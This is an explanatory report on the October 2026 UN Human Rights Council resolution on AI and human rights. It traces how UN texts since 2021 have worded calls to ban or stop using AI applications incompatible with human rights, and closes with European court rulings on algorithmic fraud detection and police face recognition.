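# The October 2026 UN Human Rights Council resolution and the banning of AI applications that violate human rights

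## The resolution and the human rights law behind it

The United Nations Human Rights Council adopted resolution 63/15, "Implications of artificial intelligence for the promotion and protection of human rights", without a vote in Geneva on 6 October 2026. It is the Council's first resolution devoted wholly to artificial intelligence (AI). It asks governments to apply international law to AI systems from design to use, to keep human beings in control of decisions, and to act against discrimination and other harm. The Swiss news agency ATS, in a dispatch published by La Télé as *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026), reported a further demand, a ban on any AI application that does not respect human rights. The meaning of this demand depends on existing law, both the treaties that define human rights and the tests lawyers use to tell a permitted limit on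 a right from a violation of it.

### The Council and its procedure

The Human Rights Council is a UN body of 47 states that meets in Geneva and adopts resolutions on human rights. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has a seat, created it by resolution 60/251 of 2006, as CIVICUS notes in *Key highlights* (2026). The Assembly elects the Council's members to three-year terms, with a fixed number of seats for each region. Because these members are governments, a Council resolution is a political agreement among states and has a different standing from a court's judgment or an expert's opinion.

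The Council normally holds three regular sessions a year and numbers its resolutions by session, so 63/15 is the fifteenth resolution of the 63rd session. That session ran from 7 September to 7 October 2026. Velez (2026) counted 37 resolutions from it in *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters*, an article for the International Commission of Jurists. Nine of them concerned grave violations in particular countries, including Sudan and Afghanistan. The AI resolution is thematic, meaning that it deals with a subject and singles out no government.

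A resolution begins as a draft by a few governments, the core group. Before each session, the Council holds an organizational meeting where sponsors can tell other delegations what they plan to submit. The United Nations' *Organizational meeting of the sixty-third session of the Human Rights Council*, a machine transcript, records the Council's president opening this round in late August 2026. Bangladesh presented the AI draft at a pre-session meeting that month. It led a core group of eight, with Algeria, Austria, Egypt, Greece, Guyana, Kuwait and Nepal, according to a release from its Geneva mission that the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com (2026) reported in Bengali. Other states can add their names as co-sponsors. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, an Oxford commentary, the law professor Yuval Shany summarises the resolution and puts the number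 of co-sponsors at 13, from four UN regions.

Once a draft reaches the full Council, any member may ask for a vote. If nobody does, the Council adopts the text "without a vote", or by consensus. Most texts are adopted this way. At the 61st session, earlier in 2026, the Council adopted 28 of 38 texts without a vote, according to the Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 61st session of the Human Rights Council* (2026). Members can also distance themselves from a consensus without blocking it. When the Council adopted a resolution on digital technologies in 2023, China and India dissociated themselves from the consensus but did not demand a vote. China's representative complained of "controversial content", according to the Manila Bulletin's *UN rights council calls for AI transparency*, which adds that governments sometimes dissociate themselves in this way when they have reservations but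 do not want to cause trouble. Adoption without a vote therefore means that no member objected strongly enough to request one, though some of the 47 may disagree with parts of the text.

A UN Human Rights Council resolution has two parts. The unnumbered preamble gives the Council's reasons and lists the earlier texts it builds on. Each preamble paragraph opens with a participle. One in the Council's 2023 resolution on digital technologies, for instance, begins "Recognizing that digital divides" and goes on to mention the inequalities that such divides may amplify. The numbered operative paragraphs follow, and each opens with a verb for what the Council is doing, such as "calls upon" states, "requests" a report or "encourages" companies. Readers of UN texts pay close attention to both where a point appears and which verb introduces it. A concern that appears only in the preamble is background,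 while a request to UN staff in an operative paragraph gives them a task with a deadline, though no verb makes a resolution a treaty.

### What the resolution contains

Resolution 63/15 has a long preamble and 23 operative paragraphs. According to Shany's summary, the first operative paragraphs reaffirm that AI can both help and harm human rights and that international law applies to its design, development, deployment, use and governance. That law may include human rights law, the law of armed conflict and the principles of the UN Charter. The Council then calls on states to consider human rights when they write their own AI rules and to take appropriate measures against negative effects, including discrimination. La Télé reports that the resolution demands human control over every decision involving an AI system and clear responsibility for such decisions. The resolution also calls for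 all countries, including developing ones, to be able to take part in discussions on regulating AI; for states to cooperate more closely and make their initiatives more coherent; and for governments, the UN and others to promote digital public goods, particularly access to digital infrastructure. Velez highlights the concern behind these last demands, that technical capacity could be concentrated among a few actors.

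The rights at stake that Shany finds in the preamble, explicitly or by implication, are non-discrimination (including in profiling), privacy, freedom of opinion and expression, participation in public affairs, freedom from violence, and decent working conditions. The preamble also covers the environment, the position of children and victims of racism, and languages with little digital text. Besides these risks, the Council lists benefits in health, education, research and access to information. It also lists safeguards, which are transparency and explainability, accountability, "meaningful human oversight", access to effective remedies, and human rights due diligence. In human rights due diligence, a government or company continually looks for harm to human rights from an activity or product, prevents it and remedies it.

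The resolution covers some issues thinly or not at all. In *HRC63* (2026), a statement that the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR) published at the end of the session, civil-society organisations welcomed the attention to economic, social and cultural rights and to the environment. They regretted that the Council had not dealt sufficiently with freedom of assembly and association or with AI-enabled surveillance, and they wanted stronger language on groups that already face discrimination. The gap on surveillance matters to the debate about bans because campaigners most often want governments to prohibit surveillance tools, above all face recognition.

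Under the resolution, the Council is also to hold a discussion on AI in June 2027, and the Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights, the UN's permanent human rights staff, must deliver a report within a year, according to La Télé. The office will write it on a reduced budget. According to the UN transcript of the August meeting, its deputy head said that the regular budget for 2026 was $221.19 million, about $25 million less than in 2025, and that the office had received only around 80 per cent of its allotment. She expected several reports for the autumn session to be late.

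### In what sense it is the first

The General Assembly had already adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in March 2024, again without a vote, so "first" here does not mean the UN's first resolution on AI. The United States led that draft, and more than 120 other states backed it (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). Its themes included sustainable development and respect for human rights.

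The Human Rights Council had addressed AI before October 2026, in its 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025 resolutions on the wider subject of new and emerging digital technologies. In the second of these, the UN Human Rights Council (2021) stressed safeguards and human oversight. When the resolution came up for renewal in 2023, its core group chose to concentrate on AI, according to Global Partners Digital (2023), an organisation that followed the negotiations and sent in suggestions. Shany is therefore right to describe 63/15 as the first detailed Council resolution that deals only with the effects of AI systems on human rights.

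The governments behind the text are also different. Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco, Singapore and South Korea formed the core group in 2023. The 2025 draft, the UN Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), had 40 sponsors, most of them European. Only Austria and Greece, of the eight states in the 2026 core group, were among those sponsors. The other six are from Asia, Africa and South America, which probably explains some of the new resolution's emphasis on infrastructure, technology transfer and participation by developing countries.

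### The treaties and the duties of states

The resolution invokes existing rights, and its preamble refers to two treaties that the General Assembly adopted in 1966 and that came into force in 1976. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers rights such as life, freedom from torture, fair trial, privacy, expression and peaceful assembly. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers work, social security, health and education. More than 170 states have joined each covenant, but each binds only the states that have ratified it. China, for example, has signed but not ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, and the United States has signed but not ratified the one on economic, social and cultural rights.

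Neither treaty mentions computers. The Council has linked them to present technology by repeating in many resolutions that people have the same rights online as offline. In a resolution on privacy, the UN Human Rights Council (2023) reaffirmed that principle and added that automated decisions made online can affect people's rights offline. When a person loses a welfare payment because of a risk score, the right to social security is at issue, and perhaps the right to non-discrimination, whether a clerk or a program produced the score.

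Lawyers usually divide a state's human rights duties into duties to respect, protect and fulfil. A state respects the right to privacy, for example, when its own police do not read people's messages without lawful grounds. It protects the right when it stops others from violating it, such as by passing a data protection law that forbids companies to sell those messages. It fulfils the right when it takes positive steps, such as setting up and funding an authority that handles complaints. For economic and social rights, the duty to fulfil is gradual, because the covenant requires each state to work towards realising them fully with the resources it has, but the ban on discrimination applies immediately.

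The duty to protect is particularly important for AI because private companies build most of the systems and governments often buy them. Yet the legal literature has focused more on what companies should do. In a report on the subject, the High Commissioner complains that states' obligations in the context of AI have received comparatively little attention and urgently need clarifying, according to a summary by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*.

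### What companies are responsible for

Human rights treaties bind states, not companies. To fill that gap, the Council endorsed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. The principles use the word "responsibility" for companies and "duty" for states because they are soft law, which sets norms without making them legally binding. The UN Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2023) summarizes this responsibility. A company should avoid causing or contributing to harm through its own activities, and should address such harm when it happens. It should also try to prevent or reduce harm directly linked to its operations, products or services through a business relationship, even if it did not contribute to that harm.

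That last clause covers harms far down the supply chain of an AI product. Suppose a developer sells a general program for ranking documents, and a recruitment agency uses it to sort job applications in a way that puts women at the bottom. The agency has caused the harm. The developer may have contributed to it, for instance by ignoring warnings about this use. Even if it did not, its product is still linked to the harm, and the principles expect it to use whatever influence it has over the agency. Governments are customers too. In 2025 the UN's working group on business and human rights called on both states and businesses to follow the Guiding Principles when they buy and deploy AI, and it observed that states were moving from voluntary guidelines to binding laws, according to ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*.

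### Absolute rights and rights that states may limit

Not every interference with a right is a violation. This depends first of all on which right is involved.

A few rights are absolute. Nobody may torture a prisoner or hold a person in slavery, and no aim can justify an exception. The covenant on civil and political rights keeps both prohibitions in force even in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The freedom to hold an opinion, unlike the freedom to express it, also allows no restriction. When a right is absolute, a legal inquiry only has to establish whether the facts amount to a violation, such as torture, and does not weigh the violation against other interests.

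States may limit most of the rights that come up in debates about AI, including expression, peaceful assembly and privacy. Every state does so, for example through defamation laws, police powers to reroute a march, or search warrants. Whether a particular limit is lawful depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Does it have a basis in law? The law must be public and clear enough for people to foresee how it will affect them, and it must not leave officials free to do as they please.
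2. Does it serve a legitimate aim? For expression and assembly the covenant lists the permitted aims, such as national security, public order, public health and the rights of others. Shielding a government from criticism is not among them.
3. Is it necessary? The measure must actually help to achieve the aim, and no milder measure should be able to do the same.
4. Is it proportionate? Even a necessary measure fails if it does more harm to the right than the aim justifies.

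For example, a city that wants to keep demonstrators away from a hospital needs a statute that gives it power over the routes of marches. Protecting patients' access to care is a legitimate aim. A ban on all marches through the district would probably fail the necessity test if moving the route by two streets would keep the entrance clear. A month-long ban on all demonstrations in the city would be far out of proportion to the problem. The city has to justify its restriction even if the demonstrators offer no proof that their march is harmless.

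The four questions come partly from the covenant's text and partly from interpretation. The articles on expression and assembly require a basis in law and necessity, but neither uses the word "proportionate". The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, treats proportionality as part of necessity. The privacy article prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference but lists no legitimate aims, and the Committee has based its privacy test largely on the word "arbitrary".

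The covenant prohibits discrimination outright, but a difference in treatment counts as discrimination only if it lacks reasonable and objective grounds or a legitimate purpose. A pension office may treat people of 70 differently from people of 30. If it pays less to people with foreign surnames because a statistical model rates them as more likely to cheat, it will need a far better justification, which would be hard to find.

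## What the resolution says about bans, and earlier UN wording

The claim that the Human Rights Council wants some AI applications banned comes only from one sentence in the ATS dispatch. In the version that La Télé published, the agency wrote, "Toute application qui n'honorerait pas les droits humains doit être bannie" (any application that did not honour human rights must be banned). ATS put no quotation marks around the sentence, so it is a journalist's paraphrase in French and does not show that the resolution itself uses the word "banned". ATS also did not give a paragraph number, an operative verb or an addressee.

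Older UN texts suggest that the agency's verb is too strong. Since at least 2021, UN officials and governments have written about AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law, and the governments have mostly used milder verbs than the officials. In December 2023 the General Assembly called on states to stop using such applications. Resolution 63/15 probably repeats that call in some form. The evidence for this reading is circumstantial and depends on small differences in wording.

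### The sentence in the dispatch

Just before the sentence about a ban, ATS reports that every stage of an AI system, from manufacture to use, must conform to international law. This could suggest that the ban covers development too, but the wording is ambiguous because "application" has two meanings in French, as in English. It can mean a product, such as a face recognition program, or a use of that product, such as scanning the crowd at a demonstration. A ban on the product would stop a company from building it, while a ban on that use would still allow the company to sell the program for unlocking phones.

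ATS's description of the applications to be banned is also unusually wide. It covers applications that do not honour human rights, while most UN texts refer to applications that *cannot* be operated lawfully. For example, a hiring tool that ranks women below equally qualified men does not comply with human rights law today, but its developer may be able to retrain and test it until it does. An application that cannot comply cannot be repaired this way. Far fewer systems fit that description, and deciding which ones do requires its own legal analysis.

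News agencies have dropped the "cannot" before. In 2021, Computer Weekly's *UN human rights chief calls for moratorium on AI technologies* reported that Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had called for a ban on AI applications "that cannot be used in compliance with" human rights law. Keaten and O'Brien's Associated Press article, *UN urges moratorium on use of AI threatening human rights*, reported the same call as one to ban applications that "did not comply". Dropping "cannot" turns a narrow category into a very broad one. ATS may have shortened the 2026 text in the same way.

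Finally, ATS does not specify who must do the banning, and what it requires would be quite different depending on who that is. A parliament can forbid a practice for everyone in the country, a police force can only stop its own officers from engaging in it, and a company can withdraw its own product.

### Ban, moratorium, refraining and compliance

Suppose a welfare ministry buys software that scores claimants for their likelihood of fraud, and the software gives people of foreign origin worse scores for no good reason. A demand that such software "must be banned" could lead to at least four outcomes.

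Parliament could forbid this kind of scoring by law. The prohibition would bind the ministry and every other public body, and also the vendor if parliament drafted it that way. Courts could enforce it with fines or injunctions. It would last until parliament repealed it, even if the ministry's leadership changed. This is a ban in the ordinary sense, and it can still contain exceptions.

Under a moratorium, parliament or the government would suspend the scoring until stated conditions were met, for example until an independent audit found no unjustified difference between groups. The length of the suspension depends heavily on who decides that the conditions have been met. It could be short if the ministry may certify its own software, but it can last as long as a ban if an outside regulator must approve the software and the vendor never produces the evidence.

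The ministry could also refrain from using the software by switching it off, which needs no statute and carries no penalty. The vendor could still sell the same product to the city council, and the next minister could switch the ministry's software back on. Refraining gives this ministry's claimants the same relief as a ban, at least for now, but it protects no one else.

Under a compliance standard, the ministry could keep the software as long as its use was lawful. The ministry might remove the data that produced the skewed scores, have an official check each case, and give claimants a way to appeal. If none of that worked, it would have to stop using the software. This standard adds little to the existing duties of states that have ratified the human rights covenants.

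The ATS sentence combines elements of these. Its test is general compliance with human rights, with no list of forbidden systems, but the consequence of failing is a ban. Bachelet used much the same combination in 2021.

### Bachelet's call in 2021

Bachelet made her call when her office, the Office of the High Commissioner (OHCHR), published *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), a report to the Council. The report examines how AI makes it easier to intrude on privacy in four sectors and makes recommendations to states and businesses.

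She called for an outright ban on applications that cannot be used in line with human rights law. For systems that pose a serious risk to rights, she wanted a moratorium on sale and use, at least until adequate safeguards were in place, as Computer Weekly reported. A moratorium makes sense only if safeguards might make a system lawful, and in that case a permanent ban would go further than necessary.

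Her examples followed the same division. Keaten and O'Brien gave government "social scoring", in which the authorities judge people by their behaviour, as something countries should prohibit. They listed face-scanning systems that track people in public spaces under the moratorium. Face recognition, the technology that campaigners most want governments to outlaw, was therefore on the milder of her two lists. The report itself recommends suspending remote biometric recognition (identifying people at a distance, usually by their faces) in public spaces until the authorities can show that it meets privacy and data protection standards and has no significant problems with accuracy or discrimination.

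The International Commission of Jurists read the call in the same way. In a statement to the Council (*UN*), it welcomed both a ban on applications that cannot comply and a moratorium on remote biometric recognition.

As High Commissioner, Bachelet could use the word "ban" more freely than a group of governments can, because she did not need the agreement of any state that runs the systems in question. The governments that drafted the later resolutions kept much of her description of the problem but replaced "ban" with a different verb.

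In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. It states that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. UN texts on AI rarely name specific practices in this way. However, the wording "should not" is not legally binding, and the recommendation does not define mass surveillance precisely enough for a police force to know which camera networks it covers.

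### The Council's wording in 2023

The Council's 2023 resolution on digital technologies, 53/29, described certain AI applications as an unacceptable risk to human rights, but did not call for a ban on them or attach any other consequence to the label. The wording resembles that of the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which used "unacceptable risk" for the category of practices it would prohibit.

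Other parts of the resolution went further. According to the Manila Bulletin, the Council asked that data use in AI systems follow human rights law, and the South Korean ambassador, Yun Seong-deok, stressed the protection of rights throughout a system's life cycle. The United States' ambassador called the text a step forward. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) had contributed to the drafting. Its analysis, *UN HRC resolutions offer crucial safeguards for civil society* (2023), describes the adoption as unanimous, although China and India had dissociated themselves from it.

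It is unclear whether the wording on unacceptable risk caused the dissociation, because China complained about controversial content without identifying a passage. Still, China and India, the world's two most populous countries, did not fully support the text, even though it banned nothing. Governments that later wanted an AI resolution to pass without a vote therefore had a reason to be careful with the word "ban".

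### "Refrain from or cease the use"

Five months later, on 19 December 2023, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/213, *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies*. Paragraph 20(b) calls on states and, "where applicable, other stakeholders" to "refrain from or cease the use of" two kinds of AI application: those it calls "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law", and those that create "undue risks" for people's enjoyment of their rights. The call applies "unless and until" adequate safeguards are in place.

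Nearly all of this wording comes from Bachelet's two demands. The applications that cannot comply are the ones she wanted to ban, and the risky ones are close to those she wanted to suspend. The Assembly merged the two demands and gave them a single, weaker verb. Bachelet attached the condition about safeguards only to her moratorium, but in the Assembly's sentence it comes at the end and grammatically governs both kinds of application. The condition doesn't fit applications that are impossible to operate lawfully, because no safeguard can make them lawful. The sensible reading is that states should give up those applications permanently and suspend the risky ones until they are safe. A government that wanted to keep a disputed system could argue for the looser reading, under which any application might be allowed once safeguards are in place.

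The Assembly's call also concerns states' own conduct, whereas Bachelet asked states to legislate. It corresponds to a state's duty to respect human rights, while the duty to protect people from private companies is mostly left to other paragraphs. Companies are presumably among the "other stakeholders", but "where applicable" leaves open when the call applies to them. Elsewhere in the resolution, the Assembly calls on states "to consider" developing, maintaining and implementing adequate laws against violations of rights in the digital context, but that passage doesn't require such laws to prohibit a particular kind of AI.

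The Assembly's call to refrain covers only use. This looks deliberate, because the subparagraph just before it, on human rights due diligence, lists the stages of a technology's life from conception and design to sale and procurement. Bachelet's moratorium would have covered sale too. Under the Assembly's wording, a company could develop a system that no state may lawfully operate and offer it for export without going against this call, though it would hardly pass the due diligence that the Assembly also asks for.

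The strength of the call also depends on its opening verb. Diplomats generally treat "urges" as somewhat firmer than "calls upon", and "encourages" as softer than both. The UN General Assembly urged states not to interfere with encryption, called upon them to refrain from unlawful AI, and encouraged states and businesses to let everyone affected take part in decisions about AI. In the preamble, it recognized that certain applications of new digital technologies "are not compatible with international human rights law", but did not specify which ones. This is firmer than the Council's remark about unacceptable risk because it presents the incompatibility as a fact.

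Three months later the Assembly used the formula again in resolution 78/265, the US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. Many accounts wrongly trace the wording to this resolution, which is the better known of the two. It refers to AI systems instead of applications and adds a reference to people in vulnerable situations. It also omits the "unless and until" clause, which makes its wording stricter, since states should give up risky systems with no stated prospect of resuming their use. However, the word "undue" has a similar effect in practice, because a risk that good safeguards have made small is no longer undue. The resolution covers only the non-military domain, so it does not apply to AI in weapons.

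The *Joint Civil Society Statement UN General Assembly Resolution on AI*, published by the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, quotes the call to refrain but expresses regret that the resolution gives so little attention to human rights in its parts on development.

By spring 2024, all 193 UN member states had twice accepted, at least on paper, that some AI systems cannot be operated lawfully and that states should not use them. They had not agreed to forbid anyone else from using such systems, and they had not named any examples.

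### Stronger language in 2025 and 2026

The Council returned to the subject in 2025 with resolution 59/11, on new and emerging digital technologies. One result of the resolution is a meeting for governments, companies and civil society. South Korea, speaking for the core group behind that series of resolutions, told the Council in August 2026 that it expected the meeting to take place between the 63rd and 64th sessions, according to the UN transcript.

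The High Commissioner's report on states' obligations regarding AI appeared in June 2026. According to *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*, by the civil-society digital policy project CADE, the report's central demand is continuous human rights due diligence, above all in policing, welfare, migration and military use. The report thus covers military use, which the Assembly had left out in 2024. Where a state cannot reduce serious risks, the office wants it to refrain from using certain AI systems or to prohibit them.

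The choice between refraining and prohibiting fills the gap in the Assembly's formula. A state can stop using a dangerous system itself, but to stop a company or a private employer from using one, it has to pass a prohibition. Due diligence also requires a state to look for the risk first, then try to reduce it, and only then decide whether to give the system up. Giving it up is therefore a last resort, whereas Bachelet's ban applied from the start to anything that could not comply.

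In July 2026 the Council adopted a resolution on media freedom that reportedly contains the view that nobody should develop or use AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. If that is right, the Council extended the principle from use to development three months before it adopted resolution 63/15. Under a rule that covers only use, for example, a company could still build spyware for use against journalists and look for a buyer, but a rule on development would mean it should not start building the spyware.

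Bachelet's successor, Volker Türk, made a more specific request on 7 September 2026, the day the Council's autumn session opened. He called for international "red lines" for AI, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). A red line is a limit that nobody may cross, whatever the expected benefit. Türk proposed common safety limits with independent verification, in which someone other than the developer or government concerned would check whether it had kept to the limits.

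The Assembly's formula includes neither common limits nor verification. It asks states to avoid AI that is impossible to operate lawfully, but each government decides which of its own systems fit that description, and few governments conclude that their own police are acting illegally. Common limits would remove some of that discretion, and verification would expose a government that misjudged or concealed its systems. States would have to negotiate each limit, which is probably why an official proposed the scheme rather than a group of states.

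| Text | What it asks for | Which AI | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHCHR, 2021 (Bachelet) | Ban | Applications that cannot comply with human rights law | States |
| OHCHR, 2021 (Bachelet) | Moratorium on sale and use until safeguards exist | Systems that pose a serious risk to rights | States |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | "Should not be used" | Social scoring and mass surveillance | Mainly states |
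| Council resolution 53/29, 2023 | No ban; a description as an unacceptable risk | Certain AI applications | Nobody in particular |
| UN General Assembly, resolution 78/213, 2023 | Refrain from or cease use, unless and until safeguards exist | Applications that are impossible to operate lawfully or pose undue risks | States and, where applicable, others |
| General Assembly resolution 78/265, 2024 | Refrain from or cease use | Systems of the same two kinds, outside the military | States and, where applicable, others |
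| High Commissioner's report, June 2026 (CADE) | Refrain from use, or prohibit | Certain systems whose serious risks states cannot reduce | States |
| Council resolution on media freedom, July 2026 | Reportedly, no development or use | Applications that cannot comply | Not reported |
| Türk's speech, September 2026 (Arete News) | Red lines with independent verification | AI that crosses common safety limits | Governments, by international agreement |
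| Council resolution 63/15, October 2026 (La Télé) | "Must be banned", in the ATS paraphrase | Any application that does not honour human rights | Not reported |

### What is new in October 2026

The best clue to the wording of resolution 63/15 is the opening of the ATS dispatch, which mentions the need to prevent individual harm caused by AI systems. That phrase is slightly odd for a news story, but it closely matches the start of paragraph 20(b) of UN General Assembly resolution 78/213, which calls on states "to prevent harm to individuals caused by artificial intelligence systems". The same sentence then calls on them to refrain from or cease using unlawful applications. UN drafters reuse language that governments have already accepted so they don't have to negotiate it again. If the sponsors of 63/15 copied the first half of the sentence, they probably copied the second half too, and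 ATS paraphrased it as "must be banned".

Other parts of the dispatch fit the same source. ATS reports demands for human control over decisions that involve AI and for clear responsibility. The Assembly had asked in paragraph 20(a) for "human oversight, accountability and legal responsibility". On legislation, ATS reports only that states should *consider* the effects of AI on human rights when they draw up laws and regulations. If the Council had wanted parliaments to outlaw a class of applications, this would have been the natural place to ask for it.

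The sponsors' statements support the same reading. When Bangladesh announced the draft in August 2026, its representative promised a balanced text that would build on existing UN work and that the Council could adopt by consensus. Egypt's representative wanted the development and use of AI to "remain consistent with existing international human rights law", which is a compliance standard. Neither mentioned a ban, according to the United Nations transcript. At the same meeting, South Korea asked for coherence across the Council's work and good use of existing processes, perhaps partly because a second group of states was now proposing its own AI text. Given these statements, one would not expect governments to agree on the strongest verb in the series.

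There is some evidence against this reading. Sponsors often announce a draft in blander terms than they later negotiate, and the language on AI had become firmer over the summer. A drafter could have borrowed "prohibit" from the June report, and "bannir" is a fair French equivalent. The journalist may also have had in mind a sentence like the one in the media freedom resolution, which says that nobody should develop or use such applications. That wording is closer to a ban than a call to refrain, but it still does not ask anyone to pass a law. A call to refrain from use, or a statement that such applications should not exist, is more likely than a demand for legal prohibition, but only the official text can confirm this.

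If the ATS translation is accurate, the resolution goes further than earlier UN texts agreed among governments. The Council would have used the same verb as Bachelet did in 2021 but applied it to a wider class of AI, since her ban covered only applications that cannot comply with human rights law. That would be a considerable step for a body whose members include governments with large surveillance systems, and it would be surprising if nobody requested a vote on it.

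On the more probable reading, the demand is almost three years old. ATS also reports the idea that human rights law covers every stage of an AI system, but the Assembly had already affirmed in 2023 that states must respect and protect rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The demand's placement and sponsors are new. In 2023 it was in the twentieth of 22 paragraphs of an Assembly resolution that also dealt with internet shutdowns, encryption and disinformation. It is now in a Council resolution on AI alone, with a largely non-European core group. Sponsorship by Bangladesh, Egypt and Algeria will make it harder for governments to dismiss limits on AI as a European preoccupation.

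## When an AI application is incompatible with human rights

Whether the Council asked states to ban certain AI applications or only to stop using them, somebody has to work out which applications those are. A compliance standard names none of them, but the argument for it is short:

1. States may not violate human rights.
2. States cannot use some AI applications without violating human rights.
3. Therefore, states may not use those applications.

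The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, which restates the duty to respect rights, but it has two limits. It covers only violations, and a police camera that intrudes on privacy violates that right only if it fails the four-part test for limiting rights. It also covers only states. Extending the conclusion to a supermarket requires a further premise, that the state's duty to protect people requires it to stop the supermarket from using the application. Governments may choose how to protect people, for instance through licences, fines or data protection rules, so the argument supports a ban on private use only if these milder means would fail.

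Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. One example is enough to prove it, and the absolute right not to be tortured provides one. A security service might order a program that reads prisoners' pain responses so that interrogators can torture them more effectively. No statute, audit or appeal procedure could make its use lawful, because torture is never lawful.

Such cases are rare and uncontroversial. The disputed systems affect rights that states may limit, such as privacy, and for these systems "cannot" could mean that no conceivable design would comply, that no current design would, or that a particular ministry is unable to comply with the data and staff it has. A fraud-detection program that nobody can audit now might be auditable in five years. A permanent ban therefore requires showing that no conceivable design would comply, while either of the weaker claims justifies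 a moratorium.

### Safeguards, normal use and misuse

The torture program violates rights regardless of its safeguards, as does software that finds members of a minority faith in street video so that police can detain them for praying. The purpose is unlawful in both cases, and a more accurate version of the software would do more harm.

More often, an application violates rights as organisations normally deploy it, though a careful operator might avoid this. The welfare ministry with the skewed fraud scores, for example, could repair its software, but repairs cost money and the ministry may not bother. In its 2023 privacy resolution, the UN Human Rights Council described AI harm mostly in this way. It warned that some predictive algorithms and the growing use of face recognition are likely to lead to discrimination, particularly when nobody has checked that the training data are accurate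 and representative. This implies that better data would reduce the problem. On a strict reading of "cannot", a ban would not cover the ministry's software, because it could comply. But an official who has watched ten ministries fail to make such software comply might reasonably suspend it until one succeeds.

Finally, people can misuse almost any application to violate rights. A police officer who runs a suspect's letters through a translation program without a warrant has broken the law, but nobody would ban translation software for that reason. The compliance standard should not prohibit an application just because people can misuse it.

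### Model, product, purpose or deployment

Whether an AI application is incompatible with human rights also depends on what counts as "the application". Live face recognition by the police, for example, relies on a model, a trained neural network that turns a picture of a face into a series of numbers. The same model has harmless uses, so it would be odd to call it incompatible with human rights. The police buy a product that combines a model with cameras, a watchlist and software that alerts officers to a match. This product has lawful uses, such as finding a missing child, and unlawful ones.

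Purposes are easier to judge. Searching for people wanted on a court warrant is very different from identifying everyone at a peaceful demonstration, even if the equipment is the same. A single deployment, such as on one street on one afternoon, is easier still. A court can establish who was on the watchlist, how many people walked past and which rules the officers followed, but its ruling may apply only to that deployment.

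Assessing a narrower unit makes a violation easier to find, but the finding rules out less. For a ban, purpose is usually the best unit because it is specific enough for a legislator to judge and general enough to guide other police forces.

The timing of the assessment also matters. *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, defines procurement as acquiring a system and deployment as making it operational in the real world. A ministry that waits until deployment to assess a system has already paid for it, and may find that its contract gives it no right to see how the system works.

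### What the courts have condemned

Courts have applied these tests to real systems, mainly in Europe. The four rulings below concern the European Convention on Human Rights, a regional treaty whose test for limiting rights closely resembles the UN covenant's. Article 8 of the convention protects private life.

**SyRI (Netherlands, 2020).** SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, was a Dutch government system for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. It could combine 17 categories of data about residents, including their work, housing, debts and benefits. A risk model then flagged people for investigation. The authorities used SyRI in poor districts. They did not tell those flagged, and they kept the model secret, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise adapt their behaviour. A coalition of civil-society organisations and two writers sued the state.

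On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled in their favour. It accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology to do it, but held that the state then has a special responsibility to balance the technology's benefits against privacy. The SyRI legislation failed because it was not transparent enough. Nobody outside the government, including the judges, could check how the model worked or whether it discriminated against poor people and immigrants. The court declared that the legislation had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

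The court objected to missing safeguards, so a better law might have satisfied it. But the government had argued that disclosing the model, one of those safeguards, would defeat the system's purpose. If that was true, and no independent body could have checked the model in confidence, SyRI could never have complied. A system can therefore be incompatible with human rights if its operator cannot supply a missing safeguard without making the system useless.

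**Bridges (Wales, 2020).** Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police's use of live face recognition in a shopping street in 2017 and at a protest against an arms fair in 2018. The judges who first heard his case ruled for the police, but found that such scanning interferes with private life even when the police almost immediately delete the data of people who do not match. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) recounts that, unlike ordinary photography, the scanning extracts unique biometric data and compares them with a watchlist.

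The Court of Appeal reversed the result in August 2020 because the force's rules did not specify who could be on a watchlist or where officers could put the cameras. One watchlist category, "other persons where intelligence is required", could cover almost anyone. The rules left so much to individual officers that the interference had no adequate basis in law. The court also found that the force had never properly checked the software for racial or sex bias, as its legal duty to promote equality required.

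The force could correct all of these faults by writing better rules and testing the software. The Court of Appeal also rejected Bridges's argument that the scanning was disproportionate, because it considered the scanning to have a negligible effect on a passer-by who was not on the watchlist.

**Thompson and Carlo (England, 2026).** In February 2024, London's Metropolitan Police stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, near London Bridge because its system had matched him with a watchlist picture of his brother. The officers doubted the match but questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, went to court. The force then rewrote its policy and paid Thompson to settle the claim about the old one, so the High Court's judgment of 21 April 2026 deals only with the new policy.

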